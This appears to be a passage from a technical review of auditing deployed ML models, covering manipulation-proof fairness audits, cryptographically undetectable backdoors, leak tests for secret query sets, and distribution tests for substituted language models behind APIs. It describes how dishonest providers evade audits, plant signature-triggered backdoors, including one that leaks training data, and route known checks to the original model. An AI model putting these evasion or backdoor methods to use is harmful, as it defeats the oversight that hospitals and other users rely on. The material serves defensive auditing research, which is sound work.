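The auditor wants to estimate a property μ. Yan and Zhang use demographic parity, the share of positive answers in one group minus the share in the other. An estimate is ε-manipulation-proof if it is within ε of μ(h′) for every model h′ in the version space. The μ-diameter is the gap between the largest and smallest values of μ in that space, and it measures how much the company could change the property without being detected.

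Their theory assumes that the model gives one of two answers, and that the auditor knows H and knows the population well enough to compute μ for any model. It also assumes that the company must repeat its earlier answers if the auditor asks again.

Yan and Zhang show how much harder this is than ordinary estimation. In their example, one group is a single person who always gets a negative answer. The other has n people, and the company's model can give them any combination of answers. The auditor wants to estimate μ to within 0.25. If n is 1,000, a standard bound shows that a random sample of 24 people achieves this with at least 90% probability. Now suppose all the answers are negative and the company may switch models after the audit. It can then change the answers for the 976 people the auditor didn't query. To keep the estimate within 0.25 of the truth whatever the company does, the auditor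 has to query at least 500 people.

Their proofs also use the lemma that if two models agree on every input a deterministic audit sends to one of them, the audit will send the same inputs to the other and reach the same estimate. An audit that uses random choices becomes deterministic once its random seed is fixed. A provider with a stolen key can therefore get the same estimate with any model that agrees with the original on the inputs the key generates.

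A hospital checking a model's integrity would naturally want to bound d(f, g), the share of scans on which the deployed model disagrees with the original. Known answers are still good evidence if every model that fits them is close to the original, as with the linear rule and its four boundary queries. If the provider can use any model at all, matching the known answers guarantees only that the deployed model agrees with the original on those queries.

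An auditor could try to choose queries that shrink the version space as fast as possible. Yan and Zhang describe the best deterministic way to do this, but prove that even approximating the number of queries it needs is computationally intractable under a standard assumption. Their more practical algorithm needs close to the optimal number of queries, but it must repeatedly fit new models during the audit. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) extends this work to more than two groups and tries to audit fairness without reconstructing the whole model.

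### Model capacity and random queries

The advantage of clever queries depends on what the auditor can rule out about the company's model. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, study the case where the auditor can rule out nothing. They assume a finite set of possible inputs, two possible answers and a company whose model can produce every combination of answers. For any audit set S and any model h, the μ-diameter for demographic parity is then exactly

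$$2-\bigl(\Pr(X\in S\mid A=1)+\Pr(X\in S\mid A=0)\bigr)$$

where A marks which of the two groups a person belongs to. The formula contains only the share of each group that the auditor has queried. It doesn't matter which people the auditor chose, what the model answered, or whether the auditor picked each query in light of earlier answers. An auditor who samples the same share of each group at random does just as well as any other. Querying a tenth of both groups leaves a diameter of 1.8 out of a possible 2, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 95% of both.

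If all combinations of answers are possible, a model's answer on one input carries no information about its answers on others, so those can change while the known answers stay the same. This also holds when the auditor doesn't know which models the company might use. A hospital is usually in that position, since a dishonest provider could serve a different kind of network from the one it advertised.

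This result does not contradict the experiments in which sensitive queries beat ordinary inputs, because nobody had altered those models with the check in mind. The theorem covers an opponent that can choose any model consistent with the queries it has seen.

Real models have limits, and Godinot and colleagues show their effect with a toy model, a "dictionary" that stores labels for m inputs and answers 0 to everything else. Suppose there are 1,000 people, 300 of them in the first group, and the auditor has queried a tenth of each group and received only zeros. A dictionary that can store 1,000 labels has a diameter of 1.8. One that can store 50 labels can give positive answers to at most 50 people, so its diameter is 0.24. With enough memory and few queries, the best possible audit again does no better than a random one. In their simulation, this happened with 100 queries once the memory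 exceeded 70% of the inputs.

Their experiments covered linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees on three tabular datasets, with 500 hyperparameter settings in all. They measured each setting's capacity by its Rademacher complexity, which is how well the resulting models could fit random labels. After a random audit of 10% of the data, models with more capacity left the company more room to manipulate the result. On two of the three datasets, the models with the most capacity left nearly as much room as possible.

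The settings that predicted best were mostly easy to audit, which helps if the company is honest. A dishonest company could pick a more flexible setting instead, and in nearly every case this lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

None of these experiments used a deep image classifier, but the results plausibly extend to an X-ray network, because image networks can fit very large training sets almost perfectly and still do well on new images. Godinot and colleagues give a theorem for models of this kind, but its lower bound on the diameter is zero or negative whenever the auditor queries the same share of both groups, so it guarantees nothing in the most natural case. The result for unrestricted models is much firmer.

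Choosing the queries more cleverly therefore cannot make up for a leak if the provider can fit a flexible model to the leaked queries, so the verifier needs new ones.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even fresh secret queries can miss a backdoor, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved with cryptography in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank has a dishonest company train its loan classifier. The model passes every test, but the company can sell customers a tiny change to their application, such as different final digits in the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

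The construction uses a digital signature scheme. The owner of a private signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the private key, producing a valid signature is computationally infeasible, even for someone who has seen many valid ones. The altered model treats part of every input as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the key's owner has chosen. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer.

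The two models can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A verifier who found such an input without the private key would have forged a signature. If forging is infeasible, so is finding the difference. Goldwasser and colleagues state the result for every efficient algorithm A that can query a model and then decides whether to accept it:

$$\bigl|\Pr[A\text{ accepts }f]-\Pr[A\text{ accepts }g]\bigr|\le\text{negligible}$$

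"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the security parameter, which is roughly the length of the signature. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in that parameter. The theorem holds for every training procedure if strongly unforgeable signatures exist. They exist if there are any one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Breaking one signature scheme would not remove the limit, because the attacker could use another.

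A secret key stops the provider from fitting its model to the check, but it doesn't help against the signature backdoor, which the attacker can build without knowing the queries. In the theorem, the verifier's key is one of A's random choices, and the result covers all the ways A might make them, including sensitive samples, boundary queries and queries that depend on earlier answers. Having the original model's weights doesn't help either, since they contain nothing about the private signing key.

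Sending more queries would not realistically help either. A verifier who sent a billion queries a second for 30 years would send about 10¹⁸. At the common 128-bit security level, the chance that any of them contained a valid signature would be at most about one in 10²⁰.

A pass is still correct for the hospital's ordinary scans, because the backdoored model practically never disagrees with the original on them. The models may disagree often on scans with a valid signature, but the verifier cannot produce those without the attacker's private key. A provider also cannot use this limit to hide a switch to a compressed model to save money, because compression changes ordinary answers.

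The theorem covers only the model's answers. Someone who can read the model could find the extra computation, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to disguise in this construction. The hospital may also be able to disable such a backdoor without finding it, by adding random noise to each scan before sending it and averaging the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse this defence, which makes a small planted change lose its effect. But the noise must be larger than the planted change, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plant a larger change or encode the signature so that it survives. Too much noise will also make the diagnoses worse.

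### Later extensions

*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) applies the signature construction to privacy. Differential privacy guarantees that a model's training reveals very little about any one person in the data. The paper proves, again assuming signatures can't be forged, that every training algorithm with this guarantee has an altered version that violates it arbitrarily badly, yet no efficient black-box audit can distinguish the two. It also describes a similar backdoor for a deployed model, which answers normally until it receives a valid signature and then returns its training data. A change like this could expose a hospital's patient records while every diagnosis stayed the same. A service that returns only a class label could still leak the data, though much more slowly.

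Other results concern verifiers who can read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect from the full model, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that one of these backdoors was weak, because someone without the secret could do better than someone who had it.

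Their own construction works for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and whose remaining layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values. The trainer chooses the matrix so that adding a secret pattern to any input hardly changes the network's output. If the first layer compresses N values into M, even a tester with unlimited computing power and all the weights can't distinguish backdoored models from honest ones by a margin of more than about √(M/N), ignoring logarithmic factors. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can efficiently find pairs of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

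This backdoor suits a dishonest developer better than a dishonest provider. A backdoored model looks like an honestly trained one, but not like a particular approved model, which would have a different random matrix. If the developer planted the backdoor before approval, the original model already contains it, and the hospital's check will correctly find no change. Bogdanov and colleagues also mention two other 2026 constructions for image classifiers, one of which starts from an already trained model. These are closer to practical systems but rely on weaker notions of undetectability.

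Kaneko also discusses a 2025 paper by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, in which a defender tries to recognise each triggering input when it arrives. They show that the defender can do this efficiently if the attacker must choose the altered model from a class that can be learned efficiently from examples. The defender cannot do it efficiently for general programs of moderate size, assuming there is a form of cryptography that scrambles a program's code while keeping its behaviour.

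Kaneko's result limits attackers who can only poison the training data. If the model learns the trigger rule only from the labels of the poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and reconstruct the rule. In the experiments, when the rule depended on a single position in the sequence, attackers installed it with 86% to 94% accuracy and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93%. When the rule was too hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

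That gives a hospital limited protection, because the proof assumes the defender has full access to the model and labelled examples of the trigger. A hospital with black-box access has neither. A provider that hosts the model can also change the weights however it likes, not just the labels.

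## Measuring resistance to fine-tuning aimed at the queries

How much a leaked query reveals about an unseen one depends on the model, the method used to generate the queries, and the change the provider wants to make. A laboratory that holds the original model can measure this before relying on a query set. It does so by simulating a dishonest provider on its own machines, so the real provider sees none of the queries.

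The laboratory makes two query sets by the same method, treats one as leaked and holds back the other. It then fine-tunes two copies of the original model to introduce the change it is worried about, such as a backdoor. It trains the first copy, the control, without using either query set. It trains the second, the adapted model, to also keep giving the expected answers to the leaked queries. Then it runs both query sets through both copies and counts the answers that differ from the expected ones.

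If the adapted model still gives many unexpected answers to the leaked queries, the simulated attack has failed, and the laboratory has learned little about a provider with more skill. If it answers them all as expected, the reserved queries show what the leak has cost:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{mismatch rate of the adapted model on reserved queries}}{\text{mismatch rate of the control on the same queries}}$$

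A ρ near 1 means that unseen queries have kept their sensitivity, while a ρ near 0 means that fine-tuning on the leaked queries has removed nearly all of it. The laboratory can account for this loss by multiplying the earlier formula for a partial leak by ρ, so that a query exposes the altered model with probability (1 − λ)ρs instead of (1 − λ)s. For example, if s is 0.5 and the provider knows half the queries, a 99% chance of detection takes 17 queries when ρ is 1, 19 when it is 0.9 and 90 when it is 0.2.

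Without the control, a mismatch rate of 45% on the reserved queries would be hard to interpret, because it could be a small drop from 50% or a large one from 95%. The control should get as much training as the adapted model, since longer training can itself move the boundaries. The query sets also need to be fairly large. With 100 reserved queries, chance alone can shift a rate near 50% by about ten percentage points, and with 1,000 by about three.

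### What to vary

The laboratory needs to know how ρ changes with the size of the leak, so it could repeat the trial with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries treated as leaked. If ρ stays at 0.9 throughout, the adapted model is probably memorising the leaked queries. If ρ falls steadily as the leak grows, the model is learning to preserve its answers to that type of query, and a leak larger than any in the trial would presumably do more damage.

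The kind of modification matters as much. CGCL-codes' *BIV Benchmark*, a toolbox from the group that developed the MiSentry query method, has scripts for many of the changes a laboratory might try, including fine-tuning all layers or only the last, pruning, quantization, poisoned training data, unlearning, and distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the original. A hospital that mainly fears cost-cutting should start with the compressed models, since only a test on the actual classifier can show whether they have enough capacity left to keep a thousand answers unchanged.

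The laboratory should also run the test once with both sets made from the same key and once with separate keys. If only queries have leaked and the pseudorandom function is sound, the two runs should give the same ρ. A lower ρ with a shared key therefore points to a fault, such as repeated seeds or overlapping source images. For example, two sets of 1,000 scans drawn at random from the same archive of 5,000 will share about 200 scans. If the method always turns the same scan into the same query, about 200 leaked queries will end up in the reserve.

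If the key itself leaks and the provider also has the source images, λ is 1 for everything made under that key, so this case needs less experiment. A reserve made under a new key after the old one has leaked is the case worth testing, because the provider may have thousands of examples from the old key to train on.

### How far the model has changed

An unchanged model passes both query sets, and a simulated attacker can come close to producing one by accident. The more weight the training gives to the known answers, the more it may pull the model back towards the original, until the model's answers match on both sets and the backdoor no longer works.

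Every result should therefore include a measure of what the attacker achieved. For a backdoor, this is the share of triggered images that get the attacker's chosen answer, and for compression it is the saving in memory or computing time. The laboratory should also record the adapted model's accuracy and how often it disagrees with the original on ordinary scans, since a provider gains little from a model if doctors would notice that it was broken.

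The size of a change to the weights is a poor measure of its effect on the model's answers. *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2023) reports that its queries detect changes of only about 0.0001 to a model's parameters. This suggests the queries are sensitive, but a change that small could leave every patient's diagnosis the same, or could alter the few answers an attacker cares about.

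With the behaviour measured, the possible outcomes are easier to tell apart:

| Mismatches on leaked queries | Mismatches on reserved queries | Attacker's goal | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | Achieved | The simulated attack did not preserve the known answers |
| None | Many | Achieved | The leak barely affects unseen queries |
| None | Almost none | Achieved | A leak ruins this query method |
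| None | Almost none | Not achieved | The attacker passed by almost restoring the original |

The control and the adapted model are easiest to compare when they achieve the goal equally well. If the control's backdoor works on 95% of triggered images and the adapted model's works on 40%, the adapted model may produce fewer mismatches only because it changed less.

### The leak test on IBSF

Bai and colleagues ran a test of this kind on IBSF, the method that places queries where several classes nearly tie. They used CIFAR-10 and ResNet20, a small image network with about 270,000 weights. They generated 1,000 extra queries and gave them to a simulated adversary, which altered the model without changing its top label on any of them. They used a separate set as the reserve.

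The experiments used two kinds of tampering. One was a backdoor triggered by a small square in the corner of an image. The other was a much slighter change, made by giving one randomly chosen training image the wrong label and fine-tuning every layer. Both were tested with queries where two classes tie (K = 2) and queries where six tie (K = 6), using a single query per check.

The detection rate on the leaked set gradually fell to 0% during the training for both kinds of tampering. On the reserved set it stayed reasonably high and ended about 10% below the rate without the adaptive attack. With one query per check, the detection rate is the share of queries whose label has changed. The adapted models therefore gave the expected labels for the leaked queries but still gave unexpected labels for many of the reserved ones.

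This is better evidence than a test with a leaked set alone, which would have ended at 0% and looked like a complete defeat. It also rules out the simplest explanation, that the adversary restored the original model, because then the reserved queries would have matched too.

However, Bai and colleagues do not report how well the backdoor still worked at the end, or whether the mislabelled image still got its wrong label, so it is unclear how much the adversary had achieved. The adapted backdoor may have been as reliable as an ordinary one, or it may have lost much of its effect while the boundaries stayed slightly out of place. The second outcome would make IBSF look even better, because the adversary would have given up much of the backdoor's effect to pass the leaked set.

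The drop of "approximately 10%" could also mean ten percentage points or a tenth of the earlier rate. The difference is small for very sensitive queries but can matter for weaker ones. Against a different attack on CIFAR-10, IBSF at K = 2 had a detection rate of 35.7%, so a verifier would need 11 queries for a 99% chance of detection. It would need 12 if the rate fell by a tenth, to 32.1%, and 16 if it fell by ten points, to 25.7%.

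A figure of 0% also doesn't necessarily mean that no mismatches remain. If it comes from 100 random draws per altered model, like the detection rates in the main IBSF experiments, a model with one remaining mismatch among the 1,000 leaked queries would have shown none about 90% of the time. A laboratory can avoid missing such a mismatch by running every query through the model once, which takes very little compute.

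### Whether varied source images explain the result

Bai and colleagues attribute the result to the variety of their source images. They argue that queries that start from different images are unlikely to end up in the same region of the boundary, so an adversary who holds the boundary in place around one query gains little around the others.

That explanation is plausible and consistent with the result, but the experiment did not vary the source images, so it cannot distinguish this explanation from several others. A network with 270,000 weights may not have had the capacity to preserve more answers. Nothing in the training favored preserving answers outside the leaked set, and it may have ended before the model learned a general pattern. Or queries balanced between classes may be so sensitive that nearly any change to the model flips their answers, wherever the queries lie.

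Earlier leak tests on other methods suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Sensitive samples also start from separate natural images, yet fresh ones lost most of their power after a leak. PublicCheck's queries started from only about 20 images and remained effective. The comparison is rough because those tests differed from the IBSF test in leak size and other respects. Still, varied sources don't seem to be enough, and it isn't clear that they are necessary. How widely the queries are spread over the boundary may matter more than how many images they started from.

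A second claim about variety is also untested. Bai and colleagues suggest that letting fewer than all the classes tie makes evasion harder, because it leaves more boundaries to choose from. Testing this requires comparing those settings with K = 10, but the leak test stopped at K = 6. The comparison matters because K = 10 gave the highest detection rates when nothing had leaked, so a laboratory may have to choose between queries that work best before a leak and queries that work best after one.

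The laboratory can test the main explanation, that varied source scans protect the queries, by making the reserved set in two halves. The first half starts from the same scans as the leaked queries but brings different classes into a tie. The second half starts from scans that the leaked set never used. If the explanation is right, the adapted model should give far more unexpected answers in the second half. If it gives just as many in the first, something else is protecting the queries.

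SDBF offers another way to test it. The method aims for steep parts of the boundary, and Bai and colleagues designed a Max Boundary Coverage Strategy to make its queries more diverse over the boundary. A laboratory could generate SDBF queries with and without the strategy, leak the same number of each and compare ρ. Hoque and colleagues mention leakage among the risks that SDBF's developers considered, so the strategy may have been partly meant to address it.

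### Conditions beyond the IBSF test

The 1,000 leaked queries are a modest number. A laboratory that sends ten queries a week would reveal that many in about two years, but 5,000 hospitals each sending seven a month would reach that number in a day.

A provider that knows the method and holds the original weights can generate queries itself, so it does not need a leak. Bai and colleagues allow for this by letting their adversary either collect old queries or generate new ones with IBSF. On one graphics card, they needed 0.17 seconds per query for ResNet20, so 1,000 queries would take under three minutes and 100,000 under five hours. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, at 3.9 seconds each, 100,000 queries would take four and a half days. The leak size in the test should therefore reflect how many queries a provider could generate itself, since keeping past queries secret does not limit that number.

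The adversary in the IBSF test tried to preserve a fixed list of answers. With so many examples, an attacker might also try to preserve the model's answers to all queries of that type, including ones the attacker has never seen. Bai and colleagues did not measure how well this would work. The leaked-and-reserved design can measure it without any changes, because the reserved set tests success on unseen queries regardless of the training objective.

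The test also doesn't cover larger networks. The ImageNet version of ResNet50 has about 95 times as many weights as the ResNet20 in the test, and it's hard to predict how the extra size would affect the result. A larger network has more capacity to memorise a list of answers without changing its other answers, which would leave the reserved queries as sensitive as before. But it also has more capacity to preserve answers over whole regions of the boundary while changing the ones the attacker cares about, which could make the reserved queries less sensitive.

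The test also did not involve a key. The adversary received finished queries and could not compute the next set. The 10% loss therefore applies to a provider that has seen many past queries but cannot know future ones.

### Related experiments

Most other experiments on sensitive queries measure only what the control measures, which is how often the queries detect a model that nobody has adapted to them. They are still useful as a baseline. Hoque and colleagues tested 270 altered versions of three architectures, all much larger than ResNet20 or designed for a different purpose, such as running on phones. Averaged over all the alterations, the labels changed this often:

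| Queries | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | 7.1% |
| Sensitive samples | 13.0% |
| MiSentry | 20.8% |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% |
| IBSF | 45.8% |
| SDBF | 49.4% |

These figures exclude providers who had obtained the queries, so none of them account for a leak. A method can rank first in this table and still have a low ρ. For example, if a leak cut SDBF's ρ to 0.1, its fresh queries would change label less often than ordinary inputs do.

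Any such trial of MiSentry needs to reserve some modified versions of the model as well as some queries. Hoque and colleagues describe the method as generating queries by maximising the disagreement between the original model and a collection of modified versions, so testing the queries on those same versions will overstate how well they detect modifications. The reserved versions should preferably include kinds of modification that the collection does not contain.

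In work on fragile watermarks, the developer similarly wants the model to give special answers that change when someone fine-tunes it. *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation* (Yin, Yin and Zhang, 2022) trains a generator to produce trigger images for an existing classifier. The secret key is the list of labels that the classifier should give these images. A second term in the training objective, with an adjustable weight, evens out the class probabilities so that each trigger lies near several decision boundaries.

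The experiments used 100 triggers and fine-tuned the classifier for 60 epochs, or passes through the training data. After fine-tuning of only the last layer, four sizes of ResNet trained on images from ten classes still gave 37% to 56% of the expected answers on average with the weight at 100, and 23% to 27% with the weight at 800. On CIFAR-100 the average was 68%, with a peak of 97% during training. A check with all 100 triggers would still catch the model at that peak, because three answers have changed, but a check with ten triggers chosen at random would catch it only 27% of the time.

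None of this fine-tuning tried to preserve the answers to the triggers, so the results show that those answers are fragile but not whether the method would withstand a leak. The experiments also didn't rely on a secret key. The key ran through the classes in order and then repeated, so anyone could have guessed it. A leak test would be easy to add, because the method leaves the classifier unchanged and the developer can train a second generator with a new, random key. The result would be interesting because all the triggers in a set come from one generator and may resemble each other more than queries made from separate photographs do.

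The triggers of Zhu and colleagues are harder to test this way, because the developer has to train them into the model. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues found that training them in lowered a classifier's accuracy from 91.2% to 90.3%. The developer must also train in a reserved set at the same time as the set in use. The laboratory would then need to check that fine-tuning that preserves one set does not also preserve the other, as it might if the model learned both together.

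### Reading a result of zero

Sooner or later a laboratory will run its reserved queries and find no mismatches. Suppose there are 300 of them. The earlier formula for the largest difference not ruled out then gives this 95% upper bound on the mismatch rate:

$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1\%$$

With no mismatches, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of queries, so it is about 10% for 30 queries and 0.1% for 3,000. One mismatch in 300 queries would raise the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

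In a trial, the laboratory knows that it has altered the model, so zero mismatches mean the queries failed to detect the change. If the adapted model's backdoor works and all 300 reserved queries match, a query of this kind probably has less than a 1% chance of detecting this attack. Even at 1%, the laboratory would need 459 fresh queries for a 99% chance of detection, so it would do better to try another method.

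Zero mismatches can also occur without any attack on the queries. When Yin and colleagues set the weight on their second term to 1, the share of expected answers stayed the same throughout 60 epochs of fine-tuning, so a verifier with those triggers would have passed every altered model. The 3% bound that follows from 100 matches is correct, but it covers only the mismatch rate on triggers that were insensitive to fine-tuning from the start.

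In a live check, the hospital doesn't know which model is deployed, so it has to interpret the result using the trials. If the adapted models in the trials changed 40% of the reserved answers, 300 matching answers practically rule out a model like them. If the most successful one changed only 0.5%, it would pass 300 queries 22% of the time, so a pass should give the hospital little reassurance. In either case, the provider may have found a better attack than the laboratory did.

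The bound also assumes 300 independent observations, an assumption that can fail unnoticed. Hoque and colleagues found no label changes among SDBF queries once a simulated provider had filtered out those it recognised, and reported an upper limit of 0.0022%. That is three divided by 135,000, the number of pairs of a query and an altered model. But the pairs came from only 4,500 queries and 270 models. The limit would be nearer 0.07% if all the pairs sharing a query tended to succeed or fail together, and about 1.1% if all the pairs sharing a model did.

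In a leak test, the number of adapted models usually limits the result more than the number of queries. If the laboratory trains ten adapted models and its reserved queries detect all ten, the same formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of such attacks that would escape, no matter how many queries it ran through each model. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 adapted models, all detected. Training that many takes a few days of computing for a small X-ray classifier, but for a large network the laboratory may have to train fewer and choose them to be as different from each other as possible.

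## Checking language models behind an API

Suppose the hospital also pays a provider for a language model that summarises patients' notes. An X-ray classifier gives the same class for the same image, apart from occasional rounding differences. A language model usually gives different answers to the same prompt, because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each token at random from candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws the unlikely ones. An honest provider can therefore return many different summaries of one note, so the laboratory can't record a single expected answer.

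Greedy decoding, in which a model always takes its most probable token, removes the randomness but does not solve this. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts with greedy decoding to several API services running Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and ran the same models on their own machines. The API outputs never matched the local ones exactly, probably because of rounding on graphics processors and differences between the providers' software. Since a model continues from the text it has already produced, one changed token early on can change the rest of the answer. Agreeing on a random seed with the provider would fail for the same reason.

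The laboratory therefore has to test whether the deployed model draws its answers from the same distribution as the original. One answer is rarely enough to tell. If the original starts its summary of a note with "Patient" 70% of the time and an altered model does so 60% of the time, either model could have produced any single answer. Telling them apart takes about 240 answers to that prompt, if the laboratory accepts a 5% risk of flagging an unaltered model and a 5% risk of missing the altered one.

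The secret key selects the prompts, as it selected images before. It can also supply the seeds for the laboratory's own sampling, so that an arbiter can rerun the local half of the comparison. Protecting the prompts matters more than protecting the seeds, because a provider that knows the prompts can send them to the original model. The seeds alone don't reveal which requests are checks.

### The rank-based uniformity test

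*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares each API answer with many answers from a trusted copy of the model. The verifier must run the copy and see its internal probabilities, so the test works only for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. The test has five steps.

1. The verifier draws 100 prompts from ordinary user traffic and sends each one to the API once.
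2. It generates 100 answers to each prompt with the trusted copy, using the same temperature and length limit.
3. It scores every answer by how unusual the text is for the original model.
4. It finds where the API's answer ranks among the 100 local answers to the same prompt.
5. It tests whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

To score an answer, the trusted copy ranks every token in its vocabulary from most to least probable at each point in the answer. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appeared, so an answer made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero. Zhu and colleagues tried five scores, including the answer's log-likelihood, and this one separated the models best.

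If the API's answer to prompt i scores sᵢ and the m local answers score sᵢ₁ to sᵢₘ, the rank is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{m}\Bigl(\#\{j:s_{ij}<s_i\}+U_i\cdot\#\{j:s_{ij}=s_i\}\Bigr)$$

where Uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Suppose there are ten local answers, of which seven score lower than the API's, one ties with it and two score higher. If Uᵢ is 0.4, the rank is (7 + 0.4)/10, or 0.74.

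If the API runs the original model, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere in the order. A model that often picks tokens the original considers unlikely will get too many high ranks. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the departure by sorting the n ranks and comparing them with evenly spaced values:

$$\omega^2=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)}-\frac{k-\tfrac12}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

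Here is the calculation for two invented providers and five prompts:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | ω² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced values | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | |
| Provider A, sorted ranks | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.025 |
| Provider B, sorted ranks | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.567 |

With five prompts, an honest provider exceeds about 0.45 only 5% of the time, so the verifier accepts A and rejects B.

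The test uses only the score of each answer, so it cannot distinguish two models that write different text with the same distribution of scores. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal score would give every possible answer its own value, which is infeasible in practice.

### What the rank test detected

Zhu and colleagues assumed a provider that sends some share of requests to an altered model and the rest to the original. They measured how often the test rejected the provider at each share from 0 to 100%, then took the area under the resulting curve. A test that rejected 5% of providers at random would have an area of 0.05, and one that detected every mixture would have an area close to 1. They compared the rank test with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test, described below, and with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that uses the same scores as the rank test but pools them across prompts.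 Each test had a budget of 100 API calls.

| Change to the model | Rank test | MMD | Pooled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit weights | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit weights | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit weights | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit weights | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit weights | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit weights | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |
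| Hidden jailbreak prompt (six cases) | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 | 0.854–0.873 |

These are averages over light and heavy mixing, so 0.392 does not mean that the test catches a fully substituted model 39% of the time. Still, for two of the three models, the rank test did no better in the 8-bit case than rejecting at random.

The last column suggests why ranking within each prompt helps. Some prompts lead any model to use unusual words, and pooling the scores probably hides the small difference between models among the large differences between prompts.

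Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama and Mistral on 500 examples, either harmless instructions or harmful questions and answers. This was ordinary fine-tuning, with no attempt to preserve any answers. The rank test detected the change within the first of five passes through the data and scored higher than the other two tests throughout.

Mixing weakens this kind of test more than it weakens a check on a classifier. Zhu and colleagues prove that the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between the actual distribution of ranks and a uniform one. If the altered model handles only a fifth of requests, that distance shrinks to a fifth and the verifier needs roughly 25 times as many prompts. When answers are deterministic and one mismatch is decisive, the verifier needs only five times as many.

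The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Zhu and colleagues chose ordinary prompts because a provider could learn to recognise special ones and send them to the original model. They also sent each prompt only once, since a provider that caches prompts would notice repeats. For the same reasons, the hospital could draw its prompts from archived notes it has never sent. The researchers did not test a provider that knows the method, but they suggest that such a provider might reroute the prompts it expects to produce unusual scores.

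Hardware and formatting also affected the results. When the original models ran on a different type of graphics processor from the reference, the rank test rejected them between 5.8% and 9.4% of the time instead of the intended 5%. On one commercial service hosting Mistral, the MMD test rejected the model in every trial and the rank test in 19% of trials. The service had been leaving out the space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space reduced the MMD test's rejection rate to 21%.

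### The maximum mean discrepancy test

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed the MMD test for language-model APIs in 2024. It needs only text from both models, so the verifier can use it without seeing the reference model's probabilities. It asks whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do. As Cai and colleagues describe it, the similarity k of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. For a reference distribution P and an API distribution Q, the test computes

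$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where x and x′ come from P, and y and y′ from Q. If two answers from the same model share 20 tokens on average and two answers from different models share 15, the result is 20 + 20 − 30 = 10. To find out whether 10 is surprisingly large, the verifier shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates. It rejects the provider if fewer than 5% of the shuffled results are as large as the real one.

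Cai and colleagues tested this on 8-bit versions of Llama models, using 25 prompts from random Wikipedia passages. For the smaller models, the test detected full substitution less than 20% of the time, which fits the weak 8-bit results in the table above. It did better on larger models, but when the 8-bit version supplied only 20% of the answers, the test detected the substitution hardly more often than it would by chance.

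The simpler alternatives tested were no better. Classifiers trained to tell 8-bit models from their originals by the text alone were right about 50% of the time. Asking a model what it is could reveal its family but not its size or precision, and models usually followed a hidden instruction to claim another identity. The log probabilities a model assigns to tokens gave a stronger signal, but many services do not return them.

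A verifier also has to decide which differences count as cheating. In an experiment in *KBF*, honest endpoints ran the right model with different system prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents, such as a customer-support role at a temperature of 0.3. The MMD test rejected 29 of the 30 honest endpoints and all 60 substitutes, so it did little to tell them apart. Zhu and colleagues, however, think the test should catch a hidden system prompt. Each position makes sense for different customers. A hospital whose contract fixes the system prompt and temperature can demand the same output distribution, but someone buying through a reseller usually has no such contract.

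### Resellers and cheaper models

Customers of resellers often want closed models such as Claude or GPT, which they cannot run themselves. They can still query the developer's official API and compare its responses with the reseller's. *KBF* makes this comparison with ordinary-looking questions.

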